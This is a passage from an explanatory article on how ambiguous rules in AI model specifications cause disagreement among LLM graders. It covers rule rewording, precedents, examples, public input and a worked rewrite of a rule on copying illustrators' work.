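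The other remedy is to reword the rule. A small language model drafted new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each of the twelve readings. In one method, the drafting model wrote ten versions at a time and the researchers kept whichever produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the drafting model with a reward based 80 per cent on agreement and 20 per cent on staying close to the original text. The table shows the best revisions that most human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning, with average entropy across 5,000 new conversations.

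| Original rule for a response | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
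| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, but one model played all twelve readers, so they don't show that different models or people would agree as closely. The first three revisions also turn a duty into a prohibition. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader could fail it under the original rule, but not under the revised one. Much of the gain probably came from deciding that an output complies if it doesn't address the subject at all. The same edit would turn "respect creators" into "do not infringe their rights", which would probably make graders agree more by removing any protection for style.

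Entropy also doesn't show which verdict the readers agreed on, so He and colleagues asked seven people whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. When the researchers selected drafts only for agreement, the rule about long-term risks became a demand for at least one original song or rhyme that promotes positive behaviour. Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but six of the seven reviewers thought the rule's meaning had changed, and the seventh was unsure.

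### Six repairs and what they cost

A developer can *name the dimension* of similarity that counts, for example by stating that composition matters and brushwork doesn't. This settles the argument about the night train's ink and blues. But it disadvantages anyone whose work is valuable in a respect that the rule now ignores, and it shows users what they may copy.

*Naming the observer* settles disputes such as the one over the ferry scene in orange oil paint, which graders failed when they judged as illustrators and passed when they judged as buyers. The developer then has to collect verdicts from the chosen group, because a model told to judge "as a parent would" may poorly predict what parents notice.

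A *record of decided cases* lets graders follow earlier verdicts when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested this approach with people and language models, and found that it worked better when past decisions were binding and when the judge received more of them. But binding decisions also repeat early mistakes. Rules about resemblance have a further difficulty, because someone has to decide which past case is most like the new one. Searching by style would turn up different precedents for the night train than searching by composition, so the record can't replace choosing which dimension to compare.

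A *numerical safe zone* passes every output below a set score without further review. In the earlier illustration of cut-offs, a million pictures included 1,000 copies. A safe zone below 0.50 would pass about 98 per cent of the pictures that weren't copies, along with 50 of the copies. Users get a predictable limit, but those who want a copy can keep altering it until its score falls just below that limit.

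The remaining 20,930 pictures would still need a verdict. A *middle verdict* such as "unsure" can send the difficult ones to a person, but reviewing all 20,930 at two minutes each would take about 700 hours. Human review would also be too slow for a filter that has to answer while the user waits. Reviewers need a clear rule as much as the graders do, or they will disagree too.

Adding examples on both sides of the line is probably the best-supported repair. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe earlier studies in which representative examples tended to improve agreement between automated graders and people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. The examples have to be close to the line to help. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) includes a way to find them, which is to give a language model two versions of a policy and ask for scenarios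 that comply with one and violate the other. For the creators rule, one version might protect style and the other only composition. A new scene in the illustrator's ink style would then distinguish the two versions, but a recited song would not.

All six repairs make the rule longer, and length causes its own problems. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave six models a simplified set of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The models applied a rule more leniently when they were given it with the others than when they were given it alone. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but not when given the whole set.

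The verdict on the full set of rules contradicted the verdicts on separate rules in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of conversations with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of that increase is expected, because 57 separate questions give a model 57 chances to find a violation. But the leniency towards individual rules is a problem for a developer who adds clauses to an already long document. Requiring the models to go through every rule reduced the inconsistency for three of them and increased it for two. Liao and colleagues had more success with training one model to be consistent, and with revising the rules to state how they interact.

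### Hard examples or good judgment

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 Model Spec have overdetermined answers, meaning that several reasons lead to the same answer and any one would be enough. Suppose an example shows the model refusing to trace the ferry drawing for a user who plans to sell the result as a lost original. The picture would be a copy, the sale would be fraud, and the artist hasn't agreed. A grader can learn from this that the model should refuse, but not which of those facts would matter without the others.

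This criticism is serious by OpenAI's own standards. In March 2026 the company wrote that its examples usually involve a hard prompt "near an important decision boundary", and that good ones show a difficult conflict and a clear position on it. Easy examples show the tone OpenAI wants and can reveal that a model has badly misread a rule, but they do little for graders that already agree on easy cases.

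OpenAI argues for relying on judgment because instructions can't address every situation. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the new Model Spec warns that a model taking instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody fully anticipated. But it also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

He and colleagues partly support OpenAI here. They point out that legislators sometimes leave laws broad on purpose because they can't predict the future, and that ambiguity can reflect legitimate trade-offs. But courts have appeals and precedents to control how judges use that freedom, and the training methods He and colleagues examined have no equivalent. Forcing a grader to always apply one tradition's meaning will also make it consistent, but people from other traditions may reasonably object. *Ambiguity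 Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that different political and theoretical traditions understand common rubric terms, such as "objectivity", differently.

The argument for judgment is strongest for rare and unforeseen requests. Requests for pictures in an illustrator's style are common and predictable, and leaving them to each grader's judgment produces the disagreement that a rule is supposed to prevent. OpenAI similarly argues in its March essay that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts and that ambiguity causes more problems as models become more capable.

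### Asking the public

The developer also has to decide who should make the choices that the rule leaves open. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a model and vote on them. He et al. report that participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that won enough support within the different opinion groups.

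Some proposals contradicted each other, such as those that AI should and should not have emotion. The organisers filtered out many of these conflicts, but principles such as choosing the "most acceptable" response would still give a grader almost no guidance. He et al. observe that vague wording helps legislators agree because each side can read it the way it prefers. A public vote on principles may favour vague ones for the same reason. "Respect creators", for example, would probably win easily among both illustrators and people who want to imitate them.

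Voting on particular pictures would reveal more. People could judge the night train and the orange ferry scene before they knew which rule their answers would support. In another experiment that He and colleagues describe, participants chose rules without knowing how those rules would affect them, and this made them more concerned with fairness. People voting on the pictures could also choose without knowing whether they would be the illustrator or the customer.

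OpenAI reports that its staff often reach consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. According to Constantin, OpenAI also asked the public in October where they disagree with the balance in the new Model Spec. Such comments can reveal an overlooked problem, but the people who send them may not represent illustrators, parents or anyone else the rule affects.

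### One sentence rewritten

Suppose a company runs a tool that makes pictures for children's books, and its only rule on copying is OpenAI's sentence about respecting creators. That wording is at least as old as the first Model Spec of 2024, which Mowshowitz discussed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A revision that makes all five choices might read:

> Compare the new picture with one published children's-book picture at a time. It is too similar if an adult who knows the original book, seeing the two side by side, would say that one was redrawn from the other. Count the arrangement of figures and objects, the design of characters and any invented details. Count line, colour and technique only as further evidence when the arrangement also matches. Allow the picture if the original illustrator has agreed to it or it is a joke about the original. Labelling the picture as AI-made does not change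 the verdict. If graders disagree, send the picture to a reviewer and record the decision.

The table shows how three graders might judge three pictures, including a new one of a fox in a lighthouse. It also includes a much simpler rule that bans prompts naming the illustrator. The user named her when asking for the fox and the night train, but asked for the ferry scene by describing it. All the verdicts are illustrative.

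| Picture | One-sentence rule | Revised rule | Ban on her name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fox in a lighthouse, in her ink and blues | 2 acceptable, 1 too similar | 3 acceptable | 3 refuse |
| The ferry scene in orange oil paint | 1 acceptable, 2 too similar | 3 too similar | 3 acceptable |
| The girl on the night train | 1 acceptable, 2 too similar | 2 acceptable, 1 too similar; goes to a reviewer | 3 refuse |

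The graders disagreed about the fox only because the original sentence leaves it unclear whether style counts. It passes under the revised sentence because no published picture has the same arrangement. The ferry scene fails because the observer can now see both pictures, while a shopper relying on memory might have noticed only the orange paint.

The graders still disagree about the night train, but they now compare the same two pictures in the same respects. They disagree about whether a lone child, a window and a lamp in one corner are enough to make it a redrawing, so the rule is now vague rather than underdetermined. If the reviewer accepts the picture because lamps and dark windows are common in night scenes, graders can apply that decision to similar pictures, such as one of a girl on a bus.

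The illustrator has reason to dislike this rule, because a customer could fill a book with foxes in her style and each picture would pass. The company also needs a collection of published pictures to compare against. A company that wanted to protect illustrators' incomes would write a different rule, and its graders might agree with each other just as often.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Fleiss' kappa for the three pictures is −0.35 under the one-sentence rule, 0.55 under the revision and 1 under the ban on names. Three pictures are far too few for a real test. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the ban, even though it allows the one picture that all the graders consider a redrawing when they compare it with the original, and blocks the fox, which copies no published picture. OpenAI's rule on living artists has the same weakness when software enforces it by looking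 for names.

Han and Kim found a milder version of this problem in an experiment where five models from three companies graded news summaries, medical conversations and chatbot dialogues. They identified the clauses in each rubric that the graders disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without access to human ratings. For comparison, the model also rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

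Rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the graders on the news summaries from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, while rewriting random clauses produced little of that gain. But the graders' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. In all three sets, the graders agreed with people slightly less after disputed clauses were rewritten than after random ones were, although each difference could be due to chance.

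One possible explanation is that the rewritten clauses moved the graders towards an interpretation they already shared. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the clauses and was also one of the five graders, and two of the other graders were Claude models too. Han and Kim's experiment can't show whether this mattered, but a developer could reduce the risk by having people or an unrelated model edit the clauses.

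A developer also needs human judgments that aren't used to rewrite the rule. The children's-book company could ask parents who know the original books to judge a few hundred pairs of pictures, then check whether each new wording makes the graders agree with the parents more often. The ban on names would do badly on that test, no matter how well the graders agreed with each other.
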